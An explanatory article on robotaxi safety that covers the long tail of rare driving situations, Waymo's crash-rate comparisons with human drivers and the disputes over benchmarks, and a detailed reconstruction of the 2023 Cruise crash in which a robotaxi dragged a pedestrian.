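# What Self-Driving Cars' Rare Failures Show About the Limits of Trustworthy Autonomy

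## What is the long tail of driving, and why might it limit autonomy?

Robotaxis, which are cars that carry passengers for hire with no human driver, have operated on public streets in the United States and China for several years. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Yet robotaxis still fail in situations that most people would find strange but manageable. Engineers disagree about whether these failures are evidence of a limit on what driverless cars can do or problems that remain to be fixed.

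One such failure happened in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the center turn lane. The pickup's front wheels, which were trailing, were turned sharply, so it hung diagonally into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars made contact at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

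Driving software is the whole automated system that perceives, predicts, plans and controls the car, which the industry calls an "automated driving system". *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo's researchers, describes the traditional design as a chain of separate stages. Something unfamiliar can arise at any of these stages.

Perception turns the signals from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. The pickup's nose pointed at the car behind it, so a perception stage might have labelled it as oncoming traffic, or merged it with the tow truck into one long vehicle. Prediction then forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) places the fault in this stage, attributing a wrong forecast of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between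 the two trucks. The company gave no fuller explanation, and left blank the regulator's box for the cause of the defect. A plausible explanation is that the pickup neither moved in the direction it pointed, as most vehicles do, nor followed the tow truck, as most towed vehicles do.

Planning chooses a path that avoids the forecast positions of other road users. If a forecast is wrong, the planner can choose a collision course even while working as designed. It can also fail with a perfect forecast when the scene calls for a judgement about rules. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) gives the example of a worker waving traffic through a red light, where a cautious planner tends either to break a rule unsafely or to not move. Control, the last stage, turns the path into steering and braking, which a patch of spilled sand on a dry road can disrupt. Some newer designs replace this chain with a single "end-to-end"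 network that maps sensor data directly to driving actions. The same errors can occur in such a network, but they are harder for engineers to locate.

Waymo had installed a fix in every affected car by 12 January 2024, and the next month it filed a software recall, which is a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is a software change. The filing covered 444 vehicles and listed all of them as having the defect. Two cars with identical software hitting the same truck within minutes is close to what one should expect, though it would be an odd coincidence for two human drivers. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning one fault that shows up in many cars at once because they all run the same software or rely on the same support. Sharing software also meant that one update could fix the whole fleet.

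### Rare, unseen and misread

The long tail of driving is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together come up regularly. Xu and colleagues made a rough estimate of its size by searching 6.4 million miles of recent driving logs for difficult scenes, such as construction zones, animals or furniture on the road, and vehicles cutting in. An automated filter picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of what it found, leaving 0.03 percent of the driving, or roughly one mile in three thousand. The researchers judged these scenes hard, but a car did not necessarily fail in them. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles passes through about three hundred miles of such scenes.

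Collecting more driving data is a slow way to capture the rare events in the long tail. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, compares the problem in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* to learning about a lottery by buying a million tickets. That sounds like a large sample, but it probably won't include a grand prize, so the buyer will learn nothing about the outcome that matters most. Koopman treats severe crashes the same way, except that the rare outcome is a terrible loss instead of a prize.

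An edge case is a rare situation that the driving software may handle badly. Researchers use the term loosely. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) treats "edge case", "corner case" and "out-of-distribution" as near-synonyms. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use "edge case" to mean a statistical outlier at the boundary of the conditions a system is meant for. Koopman uses it to mean anything that the training data under-represents, however common it is on the street.

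A situation is "out-of-distribution" if it is unlike the data and tests used to build a system, and a situation can be rare without being out-of-distribution. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define the idea mathematically. Let P be the distribution of the training data, x a new sensor reading and y its correct label. The reading is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data contain practically nothing like it. What counts as a corner case therefore depends on the system. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier taxonomy listed traffic jams as an anomaly, while some German carmakers sold automated systems that worked only in traffic jams. It also changes over time, since fog of a particular kind stops being a corner case once engineers add images of it to the training data.

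With that in hand, it is possible to separate three situations that news reports tend to file together under "edge case".

Some rare situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, appear in the software's training data. This one is difficult because the parked car blocks the view and leaves little time to react.

Others are new to the software. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. More often, every element is ordinary and only the combination is new. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding up a portable one both involve a person, a pole and a sign. A car should make a normal stop at the fixed sign, but at the portable one it should wait until the worker turns the sign around.

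The software also misinterprets some situations it has encountered many times. School buses are common on American streets, but Waymo disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would sometimes stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on while the lights were still flashing.

More examples can help the software handle a rare situation. If nobody has recorded a situation, there are no examples to add in advance, so the software has to work from general knowledge, slow down or get help. A shortage of examples is a less likely cause of the school bus failures than how the software used the examples it had. Real cases do not always fit one category. Tow trucks are common, but Waymo judged the Phoenix arrangement "exceptionally rare", and only Waymo can tell whether its logs held anything close to it.

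### Levels, boundaries and human help

Most cars with automated features on the road today are not robotaxis. The usual terms for levels of automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the car may steer or brake, but a person must supervise it throughout. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the software does all the driving and must be able to bring the car to safety without a person standing by to take over. Level 5 would remove Level 4's limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

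Those limits make up the operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the driving software. Draft United Nations rules, summarised by the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), require a manufacturer to describe all of these, along with the other road users it expects. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for self-driving systems in June 2026. A geofence, the map boundary that a robotaxi may not cross, is only one part of the operational design domain, so snow can put a car outside its domain even when it is well inside its geofence.

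In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers the car's questions or suggests a path, usually without steering the car. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Under SAE's standard, if a remote person steers and brakes in real time, that is remote driving and does not count as automation.

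When a self-driving car cannot or should not continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state. It may pull off the road or stop in its lane, though stopping in the lane is safer in some places than in others.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Its main American rivals are Tesla, which also sells driver assistance to private owners, and Amazon's Zoox. The leading Chinese fleets are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Scott (2026), in *Waymo Holds Robotaxi Lead As Chinese Rivals Close The Gap Globally*, still put Waymo ahead in June.

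### Cap or delay

The cap claim is that driving software will level off short of what unrestricted driverless service requires, because of failures in unfamiliar situations. More miles, more data and better models would never overcome this limit, because new kinds of failure would keep appearing about as fast as engineers fixed the old ones. The delay claim is that such failures only postpone autonomy. Each round of repairs or better model would lower the failure rate, until it was low enough for the public to accept.

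People on both sides can agree on every failure to date and still disagree about how the failure rate will change from here. Neither side's claim depends on perfection. Koopman says developers need to catch enough edge cases that society will accept the remaining risk, a much weaker requirement than catching them all.

Schmidt and colleagues' definition seems to support the view that the long tail delays autonomy rather than capping it, since adding the right data removes any given corner case. But the total may still shrink too slowly to be useful, depending on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018) contrasted a world with a hundred kinds, which testing can largely clear, with a world of a hundred thousand, which testing barely reduces. Koopman's more recent view is close to the claim that the long tail caps autonomy. He thinks a solution is "easily a decade away", if one is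 possible at all, and expects robotaxis to rely on remote staff in the meantime.

The common argument that autonomy has a limit because edge cases are endless is incomplete, since human drivers face them too. Tech Brew (2026) describes edge cases as theoretically infinite in variety and a continuing barrier to wide adoption. Koopman argues that human drivers cope because they understand enough about the world to extrapolate, and because they notice when something feels wrong and slow down. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that performance drops sharply in rare events, and calls for software that can reason about unprecedented scenes rather than for more recorded scenes. If that is right, the long tail may limit learning from examples and delay autonomy, possibly for a long time, without permanently limiting it.

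It also matters what the ceiling is supposed to be on, because "autonomy" covers at least three things.

Average safety means how often the cars crash per mile. The usual measure compares their crash rate over rider-only miles with a human benchmark. Rider-only miles are those driven with no human driver or safety supervisor in the car, and the human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Range means the places and conditions in which the cars can work. Independence from human help means how little the cars rely on remote assistants or on staff who go out to collect stranded cars.

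If construction zones cause trouble, a company can keep its cars away from them and give up some range, or put more people on call and give up some independence. In either case, its average safety may not suffer. In autumn 2026, Waymo expanded its service area and then cut back the types of road it covered. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported the expansion, across five areas, in late October. Three weeks later, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) discussed that withdrawal alongside the company's claim to a much better crash record than people have. Waymo had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway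 operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The evidence for a cap on average safety, range or independence therefore has to be judged separately. Crash rates are evidence about average safety, but only for the roads and hours in which a company chose to drive. Expansions, bans and withdrawals are evidence about range, though they depend on money and politics as well as technology. The evidence about independence is how often the cars need a person and what happens when nobody answers in time.

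## How do robotaxi crash rates compare with those of human drivers?

Calculating a crash rate requires counts of both crashes and miles driven, and Waymo is the main robotaxi company that publishes both. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

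| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over the whole distance, these rates work out to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the totals are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Based on the city figures, one of Waymo's three appears to have happened in the Phoenix area and two in San Francisco.

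The reductions vary a good deal by type of crash. These are the larger groups among the injury crashes:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
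| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (others began the crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers'. In most of Waymo's, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the federal crash reports of every American operator and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Among human drivers, the ratio is one to one. A driver can do little about a car coming up too fast behind, so a smaller reduction in these crashes is unsurprising.

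The best independent estimate gives little support to the idea that robotaxis brake in ways that surprise other drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be zero.

Police have usually blamed the other party in Waymo crashes. Arizona's Family, a Phoenix news outlet, collected police reports on 71 of these crashes, and officers had faulted the Waymo car in 13 percent of them, according to Boing Boing (2025).

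### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo's crash count starts with reports to NHTSA. Since 2021, a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, including many that a human driver would not report to the police. Waymo counts an injury crash if the report alleges that anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car. For the most serious category, it requests the police report and counts the crash if officers recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. If the police report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown" in that category.

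The human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, leaving out freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the human rate of one per 100 miles. Using one per 200 miles would make robotaxis look about twice as dangerous as they are.

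Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Waymo makes this correction only for its any-injury benchmark. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower.

Since March 2025, as Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes, the company has also adjusted for where in each city its cars drive. It divides the map into cells and calculates

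B = Σ wᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so a fleet that works mainly downtown gets a higher benchmark. This has a large effect on the city results. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but its own crash rates in the two cities are close (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles). Most of the contrast comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

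The last step is to allow for chance. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k crashes when λ are expected is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. For an observed count of three, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent. Even three crashes are therefore enough to rule out luck as the explanation, but the interval assumes the benchmark is correct, and an error in the benchmark could be larger than the error from chance.

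Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes grew from 92 percent in March 2026, after 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026), to 94 percent in its June update, after 220 million. These figures are consistent with the number of serious crashes staying at three while the fleet drove another 100 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 21. Late police reports may account for part of the change, because the newest crashes are the most likely to still be marked "unknown".

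### What other studies found

Waymo's employees wrote most of the research behind this method, though much of it has passed peer review. The largest peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Semafor's *Waymo's driverless vehicles outperform humans on safety* (2025) listed its main results as 92 percent fewer pedestrian injuries, 82 percent fewer injuries to cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 percent fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections. Later figures, which cover nearly five times the distance, are similar.

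Insurance claims allow a comparison that does not rely on police reports. They also partly reflect fault, because liability claims are for harm that the insurer's customer caused. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims, over 3.8 million miles. A second study covered about 25 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

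The most independent test comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. To account for under-reporting, they read descriptions of 736 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. Only 22 percent met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower for all crashes and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries.

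Their city results are less uniform. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. The choice of benchmark also matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate for injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure for human drivers. They used the whole urbanised area, did not weight it towards the districts where robotaxis operate, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Their comparison still gives Waymo 76 percent fewer injury crashes, partly because they also excluded its most trivial incidents. The reduction is therefore large under two quite different methods, although its exact size varies.

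### Disputes over the benchmark

Several researchers think the comparison makes Waymo look safer than it is. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, says that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Crashes on slower roads are usually less severe, and in the IIHS data nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 or below, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Waymo's location weighting partly corrects for this by comparing driving in the same neighbourhoods, but it cannot distinguish a side street from a busy road a block away.

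The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This omission may not favour Waymo, since 41 percent of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results do not cover winter driving. They also do not cover freeways, where Waymo stopped driving in November.

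Another objection is that robotaxis have fewer people inside to injure, since they have no driver and often no passenger. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California involves no passengers, and that he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis for that reason alone. Jang measured how empty cars affect the severity of crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the 28 percent rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

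Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The second point is a good one because Waymo's airbag crashes are down by 82 percent, the same as its injury crashes. That would be a strange coincidence if empty seats explained most of the drop in injuries.

The choice of human drivers for the comparison also matters. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo defends this as the right test of whether its service improves on current driving, and points out that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues accept comparisons with both the average driver and a sober, attentive one as legitimate, but warn that beating the average driver does not by itself make a car "safe".

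Professional drivers are another natural benchmark. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, objected that a single incident accounted for a third of the evidence. That suggests the estimate rests on three crashes, in which case the Poisson interval runs from about 0.3 times the ride-hail rate to more than 4 times. The report also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with ride-hail drivers' in New York. The comparison is sound in principle, but there are too few data to show much about which is safer.

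Liu and Koopman both object to pooling years of driving by different versions of the software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update, since a bad one could make the whole fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo answers that it tests every release before deployment, and that splitting the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both are right. Still, an update can change how a whole fleet drives at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. That and the common-mode failures described earlier are reasons to treat a good historical crash rate as weaker evidence of next month's safety for robotaxis than for people.

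Liu also complained that outsiders lack the raw data. Waymo has the stronger case here, at least on crashes, because it publishes the federal identifier of every crash it counts and its mileage by location, so others can repeat the calculation. Koopman still considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects it will be years before anyone knows how safe robotaxis are at scale.

### Deaths

Most of that uncertainty concerns deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

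In the IIHS data for the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over 271.3 million miles.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high an event's rate could be when the event has not yet occurred. If a fleet's true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so n miles without a fatal crash rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate higher than 3/n. To show that its rate is below one fatal crash per 45 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without one.

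Zipper quotes a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that demonstrating safety by driving would take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles". The requirement can be so large because small differences in crash rates are hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a fatal-crash rate 20 percent below the human one would take about 96 expected fatal crashes, or more than four billion miles. Koopman suggests that clear comparisons will be possible at around two billion miles, which by the same arithmetic is enough to detect a difference of about 30 percent.

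Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, so the rule of three does not apply to the company's record. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in roughly Waymo's first 127 million miles and reported that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In January 2025, a stopped Waymo car was involved in a fatal crash with several vehicles in San Francisco, according to the federal filing reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In September 2025, a motorcycle and a Waymo car that was turning right collided in Tempe, Arizona, according to the filing on Platform Aeronaut.

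The total number of fatal crashes through June 2026 is less certain. Waymo's category for serious injuries includes deaths and contains only three crashes, so at most three were fatal in the five areas, not counting any crashes still marked "unknown". If Waymo's fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, six fatal crashes would be expected, and there would be two or fewer about 6 percent of the time and three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. The evidence leans in Waymo's favour but does not meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

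Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a result less favourable to Waymo. Its two fatal crashes in 127 million miles amount to one per 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. But the national figure includes freeways, and it divides deaths by everyone's miles, whereas Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the comparison again mixes crashes with crashed vehicles. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo therefore does slightly worse than human drivers on one benchmark and slightly better on the other, but neither difference means much.

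Another death followed in August 2026, when a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's published comparison does not yet include Dallas. If it did, this crash would count against the company because the method ignores fault.

### Other companies

We can infer little about other robotaxi companies from Waymo's results. In its early driverless service in San Francisco, Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, including minor ones, compared with 15.5 for human Uber drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 58.6 in its pilot service there and 63.9 after it began full commercial operation. Waymo's rate was based on only about a million miles and Cruise's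 on less than three-quarters of a million, but a fourfold difference in the same city is hard to attribute to chance.

Crash rates for Tesla and Zoox can't be calculated without their mileage. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not how far they drive, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues found 10 Zoox crashes serious enough for a police report between 2021 and 2024, including those with a human supervisor, against 89 for Waymo, but the Zoox count can't be turned into a rate. Their data have no separate entry for Tesla and end before it opened its robotaxi service. In January 2026 an IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was not enough data on either company to draw conclusions.

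Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their frequency, so the method doesn't need mileage. With Waymo's cars excluded, the remaining driverless cars still rear-ended another vehicle only about once for every seven times they were rear-ended. However, most of those cars belonged to Cruise, and the sample is small enough that the true ratio could be close to one in two.

The crash reports are easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. As Jang points out, a researcher who selects the reports marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because companies tow robotaxis that cannot restart themselves, even when the damage is light. In 791 of the reported crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other party's vehicle did.

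The federal order covers only American roads, so none of these studies include the driving that Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide do in China. Comparing those fleets with Waymo would require crash reports and mileage gathered under similar rules, along with a benchmark for drivers in Chinese cities. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the lack of a common measure as a source of public distrust even within the United States. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report standardised mileage by month and location.

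### Failures without a crash

A crash rate leaves out any mistake a robotaxi makes that doesn't lead to a collision. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze and jammed major intersections. A stalled car that delays an ambulance doesn't raise the crash rate, and neither do the school bus failures if a child has to jump back to avoid being hit.

Waymo's published crash rate also leaves out collisions in which nothing touched its own car. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but doesn't include it in the rate. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair. However, a fleet that often stops in bad places could cause crashes that are missing from the published rate.

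Some problems appear in complaints but not in crash data. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which displays data from California's transport regulator, shows 13 complaints and 7.1 collisions per 100,000 Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025. But complaint counts leave out problems that nobody reports. Regardless of these rates, Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, by asking whether a competent human driver would have done the same thing.

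## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian in 2023?

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise shut down within 15 months. Investigators have compared the robotaxi's behavior with that of a competent human driver in more detail for this crash than for any other.

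Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise's (2024) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. The filing contains an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of what Cruise told regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in both documents and reached harsher conclusions about the car.

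### The collision

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light on the edge of Market Street, with a Nissan beside it in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars started across the intersection. The woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently waving at oncoming traffic to let her through. The Nissan hit her without braking.

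| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
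| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi's perception worked well until the Nissan hit the woman. It had tracked her for more than half a minute and correctly labelled her as a pedestrian and the Nissan as a car. Nearly two seconds before the impact, its forecasts showed that the two might collide. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's own path. Exponent found that it did not consider what would happen if the Nissan hit her, and lists this as a contributing factor.

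The Nissan carried the woman on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, while the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent. The robotaxi last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It braked because its software detected something in the road ahead, though the software had not identified what it was. The robotaxi braked so late that it slowed by only half a mile per hour before contact.

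### What a human driver could have done

Once she had landed in the robotaxi's lane, no human driver could have stopped in time. She landed 0.78 seconds before contact, and Exponent estimates that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Exponent also calculates that the robotaxi had to begin braking at the moment she landed to miss her completely. Koopman stresses that the laws of physics allowed the car to stop, but that is true only if its software needed no time to react. Braking a little later would still have softened the impact, and the robotaxi took another half a second to start braking.

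A driver who reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian would have had more time. That impact came 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi's, which leaves about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent says drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time, and only if they had seen the collision, which glare or the windscreen pillar might have hidden. So Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too is sound.

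Exponent's conclusion about the software is weaker. It says contact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline of 0.78 seconds, because two seconds is a long time for a computer, and one of the robotaxi's cameras had recorded the impact. Cruise redacted much of the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether some other constraint explains the difference.

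Koopman thinks the robotaxi should already have been going more slowly. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing in front of it, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect them, and Koopman argues that accelerating may have broken this rule. Cruise has some room for a defence under that wording, since the woman did clear the robotaxi's lane. But she was then stranded between the robotaxi and oncoming traffic and might easily have turned and run back, so a cautious driver would have had good reason to slow down even without foreseeing that the Nissan would hit her.

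So a careful human driver might have avoided hitting her, though an ordinary one probably would not have. The robotaxi's behaviour after the collision compares much less favourably with a human's. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision based on what they had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The car would stop and stay where it was after some collisions, but pull over out of traffic after many others. In this case, the response depended on whether the software classified the impact as front or side.

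The software located the impact using the object's tracked position just before the collision. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that its lidar (laser range sensors) could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and the left front wheel had run over her. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

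The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, which led the software to treat the car's position as an unacceptable place to stop. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

The car's left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never identified or tracked them. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. One operator later recalled seeing it pull over.

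The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a sign of a malfunction and finally stopped the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to continue for up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to pull over, so she might otherwise have been dragged much further.

### An unsafe fallback

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". That fairly describes the first contact, since few drivers ever see a pedestrian thrown across a neighbouring car and into their lane, and nothing suggests that the software had been trained on anything similar.

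The pullover is harder to blame on bad luck. Cruise's software treated anything it struck, other than a vehicle or another large object, as a possible person, so, as Exponent points out, losing track of what the woman was made no difference to the pullover. The software's rules still allowed the car to drive on because the impact seemed to be at the side. That rule is questionable even when the software locates the impact correctly, since someone hit by the side of a car can easily end up under a wheel.

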